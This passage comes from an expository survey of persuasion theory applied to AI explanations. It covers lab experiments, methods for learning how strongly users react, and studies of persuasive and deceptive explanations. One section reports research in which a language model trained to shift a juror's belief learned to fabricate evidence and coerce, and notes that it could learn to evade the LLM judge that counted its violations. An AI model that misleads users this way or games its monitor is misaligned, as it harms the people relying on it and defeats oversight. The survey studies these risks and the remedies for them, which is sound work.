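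A designer does best with a user who believes whatever she is told and worst with one who never changes her mind. The working paper proves that there is no general ranking between these extremes. For any two updating rules that meet the condition and never turn different correct posteriors into the same belief, neither is better for the designer in every problem, even when one of them is Bayes' rule. The paper also finds that a customer whose updating is biased against a product may do better on average than an unbiased one.

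### Learning how strongly a user reacts

So far the designer has known the user's error, but it can also learn it from her choices. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, describe an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. One merchant may treat a warning as strong evidence, while another barely changes her mind. In their model, a user moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior:

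belief = prior + r × (correct posterior − prior)

Here r is the hiring manager's responsiveness, which is 1 for a Bayesian user. She reaches her threshold of 0.8 only if the correct posterior is at least 0.6 + 0.2/r. If r is 0.8, this is 0.85, so the firm can get 71 percent acceptance and she gains 0.18 per recommendation. If r is 0.5, only certainty persuades her, so the firm discloses everything and she gains the full 0.6. If r is 0.49, nothing persuades her and she gains nothing. Pan and colleagues prove that under this model persuasion never leaves the user worse off than having no information.

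A designer may be able to persuade such a user in stages, and a conversation with a chatbot gives many chances to do so. If r is 0.45, proof that a recommendation is sound raises her belief only from 0.6 to 0.78. If the firm presents proof again and she updates in the same way, her belief reaches 0.88 and she accepts. Azrieli and Das (2025) show in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that releasing information in stages benefits the designer in many standard settings with users who under-react, although it never does with Bayesian users. Kobayashi's *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) also studies gradual disclosure to a non-Bayesian user.

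The firm can learn r by varying the strength of its convincing explanation and watching whether she accepts. If r is 0.8, aiming for a posterior of 0.86 instead of 0.85 lowers acceptance by less than one percentage point, but aiming for 0.84 lowers it to zero. Pan and colleagues therefore have the designer start with a cautious, low value of r and test gradually higher ones. When she refuses, the designer returns to the last value that worked and continues in much smaller steps.

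If the true r is 0.8 and the firm starts with the range from 0.5 to 1, it first tests 1, and the user refuses. It then moves up from 0.5 in steps of 1/4, where 0.75 works and 1 fails. Moving up from 0.75 in steps of 1/16, it fails at the first test, 0.8125. It starts from 0.75 again in steps of 1/256 and succeeds 12 times before she refuses. After 17 explanations meant to convince her, four of which failed, the firm knows that r is between 0.797 and 0.801. It can now get 70.5 percent acceptance, compared with 70.6 percent if it knew r exactly.

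The firm's total loss compared with knowing r from the start grows only with log log T, where T is the number of recommendations. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. For a million recommendations in the hiring example, their method produces at most six failed explanations. Binary search, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining range, would use 40 tests, and every test that overshoots loses the firm an acceptance.

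The method assumes that the user decides each case on its own merits. A manager who understood what the firm was doing could refuse everything short of certainty. The firm would then treat her as having an r of 0.5, and she would collect the full 0.6 per recommendation. The method also treats every refusal as evidence of her threshold, so mistaken refusals would mislead the firm. Pan and colleagues leave noisy feedback for future work.

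### Wording that changes the starting belief

Wording has no effect in the basic model. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds it as *framing*. A framing is a message, such as a slogan or a general description of a tool, that the designer chooses before it knows the state. The framing changes the user's prior in a way that the designer can predict but not control. She then updates from this new prior by Bayes' rule.

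Suppose the hiring firm's marketing persuades the manager that 65 percent of recommendations are sound, when the true rate is still 60. In every 1,000 recommendations, the firm can now attach the convincing explanation to 186 unsound ones instead of 150. Acceptance rises to 79 percent, and she loses 0.14 per recommendation. If the marketing raised her prior to 0.8, she would accept everything without an explanation and lose 1.0 per recommendation. A framing that made her too pessimistic would help her. If it lowered her prior to 0.5, the firm could get at most 70 percent acceptance, and she would gain 0.2 per recommendation.

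When the explanation policy is fixed, a small change in framing can abruptly change the user's decision. Dütting and colleagues give a version of the courtroom example in which the prosecutor recommends convicting every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (Their text swaps the two states, but their numbers fit this version.) A judge whose prior for guilt is 0.33 never convicts, but if the prosecutor's style of argument raises that prior to one third, she convicts in about 66 percent of cases. The paper proves that such jumps are typical unless every explanation lets the user rule out at least one state. Finding a nearly optimal framing for a fixed policy is also computationally hard.

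If the designer can choose the framing and the explanation policy together, its best payoff changes smoothly with the user's prior. A small error in predicting how the user will react to the framing then reduces the designer's payoff only a little, because the designer can allow for the error by making the convincing explanation slightly stronger. The joint problem is also easier to solve approximately.

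One test of this approach used an invented clothing brand. The framing was a slogan and product description, and the signals were discounts that depended on how stylish and durable each product was. One language model wrote framings, another estimated what a target customer would believe after reading them, and a third scored the accuracy of the framings. A standard solver then found the best discount policy for those beliefs, and the first model used the results to revise its text. The accuracy score reduced the reward for false claims.

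As a check on the belief estimates, 55 people judged which of two product types a target customer would think more likely after reading a real brand's slogan and description. Their answers were combined into probabilities for the four types. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to these probabilities. Claude Sonnet 4's differed more but ranked the types in the same order, and both sets of estimates led to similar predicted profits for the brand.

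This is thin evidence that language models can predict how framing affects people. The survey covered a single text, and the participants guessed what someone else would believe instead of making a purchase themselves. The researchers then had the models improve the text and used GPT-5.2 to judge the results. The predicted payoff rose, but the researchers did not test the improved slogans on people.

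## Testing the predictions in laboratory games

Economists test persuasion models by paying people to play the game with simple objects, usually coloured balls. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, used an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. One player acted as the designer and used sliders to set how often each colour would produce the message "red", the message "blue" or no message. The other player acted as the user, saw these settings and guessed the drawn ball's colour for each possible message. The user earned $2 for a correct guess, and the designer earned $2 whenever the user guessed red.

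This is the courtroom example with a prior of one third, so the designer's best policy is to always send "red" when the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. In theory, the designer and the user then each earn an average of $1.33 per round.

The players were 384 undergraduates at New York University. Each kept the same role for 25 paid rounds, was randomly matched with a new partner each round, and learned the result at the end of the round. Sessions lasted about 100 minutes, and players earned an average of $36.55. The analysis uses the last ten rounds, by which time the players had learned the game.

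### What posterior people want before they act

In *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, Tang and Ho (2021) took the designer's role themselves so that they could control what posterior each participant ought to reach. They asked 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 20 questions each. Each question described two urns, X and Y, with stated mixtures of red and blue balls. One urn was chosen with probabilities the worker knew. The worker saw a ball drawn from that urn and guessed whether it was X or Y. A correct guess paid three cents.

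The mixture of balls represents the explanation policy, and the drawn ball represents the explanation. If urn X has a 40 percent chance of being chosen and holds only red balls, and two thirds of the balls in urn Y are red, then a red ball should raise a worker's probability for X to 50 percent. The prior for X was 40 percent for half of the workers and 20 percent for the other half. Tang and Ho chose eight mixtures for each group so that a red ball should lead to posteriors of 20 percent, 30 percent and so on up to 90 percent.

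Rational workers would never choose X at a posterior below 0.5 and would always choose it above 0.5. The two groups would also behave alike at the same posterior, since the prior should matter only through the posterior. Instead, the share choosing X rose gradually with the posterior, along an S-shaped curve, and the groups behaved differently at the same posterior.

Tang and Ho then fitted a model in which some workers guess at random, while the rest have beliefs pulled towards a reference point that depends on the prior and choose by the quantal response formula. On data held back from the fitting, its squared error was 0.042 for the 40 percent group and 0.051 for the 20 percent group, compared with 0.123 in both groups for a model in which all the non-random workers were rational. The fitted model has more parameters, but its error on the held-back data should have been higher if it had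 only learned noise. The comparison does not test whether the same parameters would describe other people or other tasks.

The shape of the curve changes which policy is best for a designer who wants people to choose X. With a prior of 0.4, a policy aimed at a posterior of 0.5 produces a red ball 80 percent of the time, and a policy aimed at 0.6 does so only 67 percent of the time. The first policy is best if users are rational, but the second does better with real workers if more than 1.2 times as many of them follow the red ball. When Tang and Ho multiplied the frequency of red balls by the share of workers who followed them, the best policy led to a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7. Their calculation leaves out workers who mistakenly chose X after a blue ball, which would also have benefited the designer. It also compares only policies that the workers had already seen, so it doesn't test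 a new policy derived from the fitted model.

In the experiment with students, Fréchette and colleagues found that most users guessed red whenever the posterior was above a personal threshold, which varied from person to person. From estimates of how users would respond to each possible policy, they calculated that a designer would earn the most by sending "red" for about 37 percent of blue balls instead of half, which gives a posterior of about 0.57. A designer who ignored the variation in thresholds would lose little, because earnings changed slowly around the best policy. Partial pooling still earned more than full disclosure, and full disclosure earned more than sending no information, so the theory's central prediction holds for users who don't follow Bayes' rule.

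Designers should disclose more when users need a higher posterior to guess red. In an extra treatment described in the supplement by Fréchette and colleagues, red was the better guess only once its posterior reached three quarters. The designer's best policy is then to send "red" for only one blue ball in six. As predicted, designers sent significantly more information than in the main version.

Other laboratory tests mostly show that designers can find a policy close to the best one when the task is simple enough. In an experiment by Nguyen (2017), designers picked from a short list of ready-made policies, and a large share picked the one that was best given how users behaved. Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov (2019) compared persuasion with information and persuasion with money. Designers kept more of the gains when they used information, and their average policy was close to the theoretically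 optimal one, though the set-up already fixed part of that policy. Au and Li (2018) tested a model in which people also care about reciprocity. They let designers choose users' posteriors directly, which spared users the arithmetic, and still found departures from the standard theory.

### Whether designers use commitment

The students' game also tested commitment. After choosing a policy, the designer learned the colour of the ball and could secretly change the message for that colour. The original policy applied with a probability of 20, 80 or 100 percent, and the user knew this probability. Designers could send any message in half of the sessions, and only the true colour or nothing in the other half, as in models of verifiable evidence.

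Commitment should have opposite effects under these two rules. If designers can send any message, users ignore a designer who is barely bound by his policy. Binding him more tightly makes his messages believable, so users learn more. If designers can only tell the truth or stay silent, a barely bound designer reveals everything, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. Binding him more tightly lets him promise to stay silent about red balls too, so users learn less. When the policy always binds, both rules should lead to the same result.

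Fréchette and colleagues measured the information sent as the correlation between the colour of the ball and the guess a rational user would make after each message. This correlation is 0 when the messages are useless, 1 when they always reveal the colour and 0.5 under the best policy for a fully bound designer.

| Messages allowed | Chance that the policy binds | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
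|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Any | 80% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Any | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| The truth or silence | 20% | 1 | 0.90 |
| The truth or silence | 80% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| The truth or silence | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Under both rules, the amount of information sent changed with commitment in the predicted direction, but when designers could only withhold information, the change was 0.13 instead of the predicted 0.50.

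In the versions where the public policy has an 80 percent chance of binding, the same people act both with and without commitment. In theory, a designer who can send any message should promise to say "red" for only three eighths of blue balls, then say it for all of them whenever he gets the chance to cheat. Overall, he would say "red" for exactly half of the blue balls. The students were more honest in their public policies, where the correlation was 0.43, than in their secret revisions, where it was 0.02. When they could only tell the truth or stay silent, the correlation was higher for the revisions, at 0.99, than for the policies, at 0.83.

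Users gave a published policy less weight when the designer could depart from it. When the policy always applied and any message was possible, users were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red after the message "red" if the policy implied a posterior probability of red above one half than if it implied one below. When the policy applied only 20 percent of the time, the difference was 6 points. The experimenter told users how likely the designer was to depart from the policy, so the result may not hold when they don't know this.

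The theory fails most in the two versions with full commitment, where the rule about truth should make no difference. The correlation was 0.77 when designers could only withhold and 0.34 when they could send anything. The second figure falls short of the prediction partly because of the measure. A designer who says "red" for 51 percent of blue balls scores zero, because a rational user would then always guess blue. Fréchette and colleagues also report the difference between the average posterior for red when the ball is red and when it is blue. By that measure, designers who could send anything sent slightly more information than predicted (0.30 against 0.25), while designers who could only withhold sent far more (0.69 against 0.25), so the gap between the two rules remains.

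Users' mistakes explain about a third of the gap. Fréchette and colleagues trace most of the rest to designers they call *commitment blind*, who choose the policy that would be best if nothing bound them. A commitment-blind designer who can send any message says "red" every time, which persuades no rational user. One who can only withhold announces every red ball and keeps silent about the blue ones, which reveals the color of every ball. In the versions with an 80 percent chance, when designers could send any message, a clustering algorithm classed 30 percent of strategies as commitment blind and 46 percent as close to the theoretical optimum. When designers could only withhold, the shares were 33 percent and 23 percent.

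The experiment can't show why these designers ignored their own power to commit. They may have misunderstood it, expected users to be more gullible than they were, or found the public policy harder to think about than a single message. A statistical model that includes such designers, along with random errors on both sides, reproduces 70 to 80 percent of the gap. This fit is weaker support than it seems, because the model's list of possible strategies comes from the same data.

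The result suggests that a rule against false statements in AI explanations could help users even where the theory predicts no effect. The rule helped in the laboratory because designers failed to hide good news when hiding it would have benefited them. A company that tests thousands of versions of an explanation on its customers may discover that withholding information works, even without understanding why, and the rule would then protect its users less than it protected these students.

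### Policies fitted to people's responses

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning*, tested whether a designer can persuade new people better after studying how others responded. Their method, HAIDNet, uses two neural networks. The first learns to predict how likely a person is to take each action, given the prior, the person's payoffs, the policy and the message. The second takes a description of a persuasion problem and proposes a policy. Training adjusts the second network to raise the designer's payoff, using the first network to predict the user's response.

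The second network can also train against a formula instead of a learned model of the user, so its policies can be compared with the exact optimum. With two states, two actions and a rational user, they gave the designer an average payoff of 0.741 in new problems, against an optimum of 0.745. With ten states the figures were 0.820 and 0.869. The network was much faster than the exact method when one policy had to persuade 18 users at once. The exact method took more than 23 hours to solve a single problem, while the network trained in a little over an hour and then solved any problem of that size in under a second.

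Yu and colleagues recruited 300 workers on Mechanical Turk and replaced the urns with a shopping task. Each worker saw a product of unknown quality, the chances of a good or bad inspection result for good and for bad products, and the inspection's result, then decided whether to buy. The first 100 workers made 20 decisions each, with randomly drawn priors, payoffs and policies, and the researchers used four fifths of these decisions to fit models of the buyers. On the remaining fifth, Bayes' rule with rational choice predicted 56 percent of decisions correctly, Tang and Ho's model 74 percent, and the neural network 77 percent. The difference between the last two is 14 decisions out of 400, too few to say much about which is better.

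The other 200 workers each faced one of four kinds of policy: a random one, the best one for rational buyers, the best one for buyers who follow Tang and Ho's model, or the one from HAIDNet. Both fitted policies persuaded significantly more than the one designed for rational buyers. HAIDNet's policy did best, but Yu and colleagues report no significant difference between it and the one based on Tang and Ho's model. A designer can therefore get most of the benefit from a simple formula and data on a few thousand choices.

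The buyers who faced HAIDNet's policy earned 0.532 per round on average, the lowest of the four groups. In the hiring example, by contrast, a firm that adapted to the user's random errors gave her better information. The buyers probably did worse because a network trained on real choices can pick up any pattern in people's mistakes, including those that lead them to buy when they shouldn't. Yu and colleagues raise the same worry and suggest adding noise to the behavioural data, so that the model learns less about particular groups, and regulating how designers use such models.

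A model fitted to one kind of user can also do badly with another. In a simulation with three states and three actions, a policy trained for users who choose almost at random earned as little as 69 percent of the best available payoff with nearly rational users.

### From urns to AI explanations

In all of these games, users know the explanation policy in numbers. The students saw the designer's sliders, and the online workers saw the mixture in each urn or the accuracy of the inspection. Someone reading an AI system's explanation sees only the explanation, and would have to guess how often the system explains a bad recommendation just as convincingly. The games therefore show how well people use a policy they have been told, which is easier than working it out. Many players used it poorly even then, so the assumption that ordinary users of AI systems correct for the designer's policy looks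 weak.

The states are also artificial. A ball is red or blue, and nobody has prior opinions about it, whereas a manager reading about a candidate brings her own knowledge and may care about the reasons given. Tang and Ho point out that infinitely many mixtures of balls lead to the same posterior and that they tested only one for each posterior. In nearly all the mixtures they tested, urn X held only red balls. People might respond differently to another mixture with the same posterior, and the difference would presumably be larger for a paragraph of fluent text.

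Stakes of three cents or two dollars may make people careless, or may free them from worries that distort larger decisions. Except in the extra treatment, a wrong guess in these games costs as much as a missed opportunity, whereas a bad hire in the running example costs four times what a good one brings in. The students also learned the colour of every ball within the same round. A manager may learn after a year that a hire was a mistake, but she never learns how the rejected candidates would have done, so she has little chance to correct her threshold from experience.

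These simplifications make the evidence on commitment convincing. Only the rules differed between the versions, so the rules must have caused the change in behaviour. Researchers would struggle to find two firms that differ only in whether they can depart from a published explanation policy. Experiments with actual AI explanations are closer to real use, but in most of them researchers can't work out the correct posterior to compare with people's choices.

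### Looking for persuasion in records of choices

In most laboratory tests, the researcher knows the designer's aims. Outside the laboratory, a regulator or an auditor may see only what users decided. Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, asks what an analyst could learn from such data. The analyst knows the prior, the user's payoffs and how often she takes each action in each state, but doesn't see the explanations or know what the designer wants, and need not know that a designer exists. Mensch proves that the data are consistent with some designer who persuades the user optimally, and strictly gains by doing so, if and only if the data meet two conditions.

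The first condition, which Andrew Caplin and Daniel Martin introduced in 2015, concerns the user. For each action, the analyst calculates the probability of each state among the cases where the user took it, and the action must be the best one for her at those probabilities. The second condition concerns the designer. No other arrangement of the user's posteriors may keep the same actions in the same states, on average over the sets of options she faced, while leaving her at the prior in some cases. Such an arrangement would give the designer the same result on average while sometimes telling her nothing. A designer who gains from persuasion does worse than average when he tells her nothing, so he would have to do better than average in the other cases, and he could have used the better policy throughout.

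Suppose the hiring manager accepted 540 of the 600 sound recommendations and 120 of the 400 unsound ones. Of the 660 she accepted, 82 percent were sound, above her threshold of 80 percent. Of the 340 she refused, 18 percent were sound, so the first condition holds. But the same refusals could have come from 100 cases with no explanation, of which 60 were sound, and 240 cases that the firm identified as unsound. The second condition therefore fails, and this pattern can't be optimal for any designer who gains from persuasion.

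Under the firm's 75 percent policy, the user refuses only unsound recommendations. Any silent case would make her refuse some sound ones, so the data pass the test. They also pass under full disclosure, which would be the best policy for a designer who shares her aims, so passing doesn't show that anybody has manipulated her.

Mensch gives a stricter version of the test for a designer who cares only about the user's actions, regardless of the state. Full disclosure fails it in the hiring example, because the firm could get the same 600 acceptances by pooling 480 sound recommendations with 120 unsound ones, identifying 200 others as unsound and saying nothing about the last 200. The stricter test can therefore distinguish a firm that maximizes acceptances from one that tells the user everything.

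The test would be hard to use on real records. If a manager sometimes refuses a sound recommendation by mistake, the data will look like those in the failing example, even if the firm is persuading her optimally. A cautious firm that aims for a posterior of 0.82 instead of 0.8 fails the stricter test because it gives up a few acceptances. The analyst must also know whether each refused recommendation was sound, and with job candidates, usually nobody finds out.

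## Judging AI explanations written to persuade

The hiring firm's best policy suggests that if designers tune real explanations for acceptance, people will follow wrong advice more often as well as right advice. In the models, a sophisticated user at least ignores any wording that appears equally often with right and wrong advice.

Real users may not ignore an explanation written to persuade. Suppose it raises reliance by ten percentage points on right and wrong advice alike, and the tool is right 60 percent of the time. In every 1,000 cases, people then follow 60 more right recommendations and 40 more wrong ones. They make 20 more correct decisions overall, which is an improvement if all mistakes are equally bad. But a hiring manager who gains 1 on each good hire and loses 4 on each bad one would gain 60 and lose 160, leaving her 0.1 worse off per recommendation.

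### Neutral and persuasive wording

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tests wording most directly. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, predict from a short table of facts whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. The model was right about 70 percent of the time. They recruited 320 people online and gave each 20 cases. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also read an explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive depending on their group. After each choice, participants rated their confidence and learned whether they were right.

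The researchers had registered in advance the hypotheses that more persuasive text would lower accuracy, raise reliance on the AI and weaken the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. They found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy, and no sign of one in the link between confidence and accuracy. Reliance differed but did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The mildly persuasive version had a weaker effect that was not significant, and reliance tapered off with the extreme version.

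In an unplanned analysis, the researchers found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. They suggest this may explain why accuracy stayed flat. An equal rise would still improve accuracy slightly when the AI is right 70 percent of the time. For example, a five-point rise in reliance on both kinds of prediction would improve accuracy by only two points, which is hard to detect with about 1,600 decisions per group.

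These explanations were also persuasive only in a limited sense. GPT-4o made a prediction and then argued for it as instructed. The designer in the models would select the explanations that won the most acceptance, but nobody did that here.

### Explanations of wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, studied explanations that were not written to persuade. They asked 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to diagnose 15 cases each. For each case, a student divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw GPT-4o's recommendation and then divided the points again. About half of the students also saw clinical reasons for the recommendation. GPT-4o was right in 73 percent of cases. The payment scheme rewarded students for reporting honest probabilities.

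The working paper's abstract and main table report slightly different effects. The abstract gives a gain of 4.3 percentage points when the AI is right and a loss of 4.6 when it is wrong. In the table, explanations raised the average probability that students gave to the correct diagnosis from 87.4 to 93.7 percent when the AI was right and lowered it from 14.3 to 9.4 percent when the AI was wrong, for a net gain of 3.3 points. If the table's effects stayed the same for less accurate systems, explanations would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 44 percent of the time. The threshold would be higher if following wrong advice were worse than missing right advice.

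Harm was greatest among students who had started with the correct diagnosis. When the AI contradicted them, the average probability they gave it fell from about 80 percent to 36 percent if they saw only the recommendation, and to 21 percent if they also saw the reasons. Students who had started with a wrong diagnosis gained the most from explanations of correct advice.

Khanna and colleagues also used how far each student's probabilities moved to estimate how accurate the student believed the AI to be. Students who saw explanations behaved as if the AI were 88 percent accurate when it was right and 79 percent accurate when it was wrong, compared with 84 and 76 percent without explanations. The AI's true accuracy was 73 percent, but that comparison may slightly overstate how much students overtrusted it, because they may have recognised a correct diagnosis once the AI mentioned it. The more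 telling result is that explanations raised the figure by similar amounts when the AI was right (4.3 points) and when it was wrong (3.4 points), so students trusted the AI more without getting much better at telling when to trust it.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of input, found seemingly more favourable results. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People corrected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that was not significant. But this estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for correct advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

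### Explanations meant to mislead

The AI in these studies was meant to be right, but *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested deliberate deception on 1,192 people. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise the rating. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. About half of the feedback was deceptive, which participants learned only at the end.

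A deceptive label alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although the researchers had not preregistered that comparison. They kept only explanations that passed a quality filter, so the results describe the better deceptive explanations.

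The trivia materials are less trustworthy. One of the paper's illustrations lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is orange, as deceptive.

If participants had known that half of the feedback was deceptive, rational ones would have ignored it, because false headlines would have been labeled "true" about as often as true ones. The experiment therefore measures how much people trust an explanation when they don't know the policy behind it, as is usual outside the laboratory.

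*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) compared explanations of right and wrong answers to exam-style questions in several subjects. The 205 participants rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale and said what their trust was based on. In about 65 percent of cases, they named the explanation. In those cases, average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, and the difference was not significant.

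The study had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations raised trust. It shows that people who went by the explanation could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had removed the explanations that language models rated least trustworthy, so ordinary explanations of wrong answers may be easier to spot. Participants also rated their trust without having to act on it.

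### Training a language model to persuade

The explanations in these experiments came from models that researchers had instructed but not trained to persuade. In the courtroom game built by Wei and colleagues, training for belief alone led the prosecutor model to fabricate evidence. The game also shows what might limit the damage from such training.

The researchers sorted persuasion into 42 strategies and classed 31 of them as acceptable. The other 11 are either distortive, such as inventing or misreporting evidence, or coercive, such as threatening the juror, telling her what probability to believe, or misstating the standard of proof. Another language model read each transcript and recorded which strategies appeared.

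After training, false information appeared in 73 percent of games with a juror who started undecided, and in nearly all games with a sceptical juror. The number of different unacceptable strategies per game rose by more than 25 percent. Fabrication also increased in two settings where the models had not been trained, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

The researchers analysed 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case, to see which strategies the reward favoured. Misreporting evidence, inventing it and dictating the juror's belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief in guilt, as were some acceptable strategies, such as logical argument. A reward based only on belief gives the model no reason to prefer the acceptable ones.

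The instructions to the juror probably make inventing evidence look more effective than it is. The juror was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence revealed would be true, and a juror who believes this has little reason to doubt invented evidence. People who know that language models make things up might be harder to fool.

Some of the fabrication was unintentional. When the researchers later asked the models whether invented claims were true, the trained models labeled more of them as true than the untrained models did. Models also made more mistakes when they answered mid-trial in the prosecutor's role.

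Wei and colleagues compared several remedies:

- Telling the model which strategies it could and could not use lowered the number of unacceptable strategies per game by 6 percent for the smaller of the two main models and 14 percent for the larger. Adding practice on clean transcripts lowered it by between 16 and 45 percent. These gains shrank once training rewarded belief alone.
- Deducting points for each unacceptable strategy cut their number by more than half in both models. Coercive strategies declined more than distortive ones. The model also became less persuasive than it would otherwise have been. For the smaller model, the average shift in belief grew by 27 percent over training, compared with about 75 percent when training rewarded belief alone.
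- Combining the deduction with practice on clean transcripts from a stronger model cut unacceptable strategies by 72 percent in the smaller model and 61 percent in the larger.
- Training the model to recognise fabricated claims made it almost perfect at recognising them, but it used about as many unacceptable strategies as before.

The same language model counted the unacceptable strategies and set the deductions, so the prosecutor could in principle have learned to use strategies that this model overlooks. The researchers checked its verdicts against human judgement on 30 transcripts, some of them from models trained with deductions, and found 95 percent agreement. But the annotators reviewed the model's verdicts instead of judging the transcripts from scratch, which tends to increase agreement.

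### What the persuasion models leave out

In the basic persuasion model, wording that makes any recommendation sound better, right or wrong, should have no effect. The experiments with medical students and news headlines contradict this. The students behaved as if each explanation had raised their estimate of the AI's general accuracy, which resembles the framing effect that Dütting and colleagues modelled. A user who responds this way is no longer guaranteed to do no worse on average.

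The classification used by Wei and colleagues also differs from the one the persuasion models imply. Their 31 acceptable strategies include time pressure, claims of scarcity and appeals to what the listener already believes, none of which has to give her any information about the state. Their 11 unacceptable strategies do not include leaving out unfavourable evidence, so the firm could carry out its 37.5 percent policy without using any of them, even though that policy removes the manager's entire gain from the tool. A rule against lies and coercion would prevent much of the harm in the courtroom game but none of the harm from pooling.

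Consistent with the theory, explanations in the experiments tended to increase reliance on AI advice, including wrong advice. The experiments cannot settle whether users would do better if they knew the designer's policy, because participants were not told how often convincing explanations came with wrong advice.

### Signs that an explanation persuades more than it informs

An emotional or exaggerated tone is a weak sign that an explanation will mislead people. People relied on the AI most when explanations were neutral, and Fan and colleagues found that neutral explanations with citations or statistics led to the most misplaced trust, while flattery and emotional appeals mostly led to less. An auditor who looks for emotional or exaggerated language will find the explanations that are already least effective. Readers also can't judge from a calm tone whether the advice is right.

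Citations and specific details are a good sign only if they prove accurate when checked. Wei and colleagues found that a language model could not reliably detect fabrication when asked to. They had to give it the numbered list of real evidence and have it match each claim to an item. A reader likewise needs access to the original source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions said they relied on the AI less, while people who used its explanations said they relied on it more. This is a correlation, and it may arise because sceptical people check more. Checking claims also cannot reveal facts that the designer left out.

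A reader who cannot check the facts can still check the logic by asking whether the stated reason, if true, would make the conclusion true. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations of false headlines left belief 0.35 points lower when the logic had a gap than when it did not. They found no significant effect for true headlines. This check also misses a valid argument from a false premise, which a language model can write as easily as an invalid one.

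Text that tells the reader what to conclude, or lowers the standard of proof, is a fairly clear sign of pressure. For example, one trained prosecutor model generated text saying that the evidence now put the probability of guilt above 90 percent. A stated probability can be useful when it comes from a tested confidence score, so an auditor has to find out where the number came from. The absence of pressure is only weak evidence that an explanation is undistorted, because penalties during training removed coercive strategies more easily than distortive ones.

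When an explanation conflicts with what the reader already knows, the conflict is a helpful warning if she really does know the subject. When participants in Fan and colleagues' study said they had relied on their own knowledge, their average trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones. Feeling knowledgeable is less protective. In the headline experiment, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. The medical students with correct initial diagnoses also abandoned them, so a reader who notices a conflict should look for independent evidence before changing her mind.

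An auditor with access to the system can run a stronger test by asking it to explain both the right answer and a wrong one, then showing each explanation to a different group of people. If both are equally convincing, people can't judge whether the advice is right by how convincing the explanation is. The recommendation itself may still be informative, because a system that can defend a wrong answer on request doesn't necessarily give wrong answers often.

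The most reliable evidence comes from people's decisions on cases where the auditor knows the truth, such as past medical cases with confirmed diagnoses. Some users should see only the recommendation, and others the recommendation with its explanation. The auditor can then measure how much the explanation increases acceptance of right and wrong advice, and must weigh each increase by what the user gains or loses from it. Under the hiring firm's policy, the explanation raises acceptance of sound recommendations by 100 percentage points and of unsound ones by only 37.5, so it seems to help the manager tell them apart. But her gains from the first increase equal her losses from the second, so the explanation doesn't benefit her.

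## Checking whether the designer is bound to its explanation policy

The hiring firm's best policy gets 750 acceptances in every 1,000 recommendations, but only if the manager believes that the firm follows it. Once she accepts every recommendation that comes with the convincing explanation, the firm has a reason to attach that explanation to the other 250 as well, because it would collect 250 more fees. She can work this out, so the number she accepts depends on what stops the firm from doing it.

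| What the firm can do | Acceptance | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fix its policy in advance, with no way to depart from it | 75% | 0 |
| Withhold evidence but not forge it | 60% | 0.6 |
| Say anything it likes | 0% | 0 |

### Talk, proof and commitment

The last row is cheap talk. Suppose some explanation led the manager to accept. The firm loses nothing by sending it, so it would send it with every recommendation, sound or unsound. She would then learn nothing from it, her belief would stay at 0.6, and she would refuse. No explanation can therefore persuade her. Both sides lose, because she also refuses the 600 sound recommendations.

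Even without commitment, the firm's recommendations can inform her if it cares enough about her payoff. In the two-state example, a firm with a weight above 0.25 on her payoff does not want her to accept unsound recommendations, so she can trust what it recommends. In the graded version, where the firm has only a confidence score, the weight must be at least 1. A firm with a weight of 0.5 would recommend too many weak cases for her to follow its advice, so acceptance is zero, but it would be 40 percent if the firm could commit. With a weight of 2, she accepts what the firm recommends, and commitment would add nothing.

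For the middle row, suppose the firm can prove that a recommendation is sound, for instance by releasing a work sample that the manager can mark herself, and cannot fake such proof. It will release the proof in all 600 sound cases, since each one earns a fee. The manager then knows that a recommendation without proof is unsound. If there are more than two levels of quality, the firm proves the best cases first. The manager then knows that any case without proof is not one of the best, which gives the firm a reason to prove the next best, and so on until only the worst cases remain unexplained. Grossman and Milgrom found this unravelling in their models of sellers.

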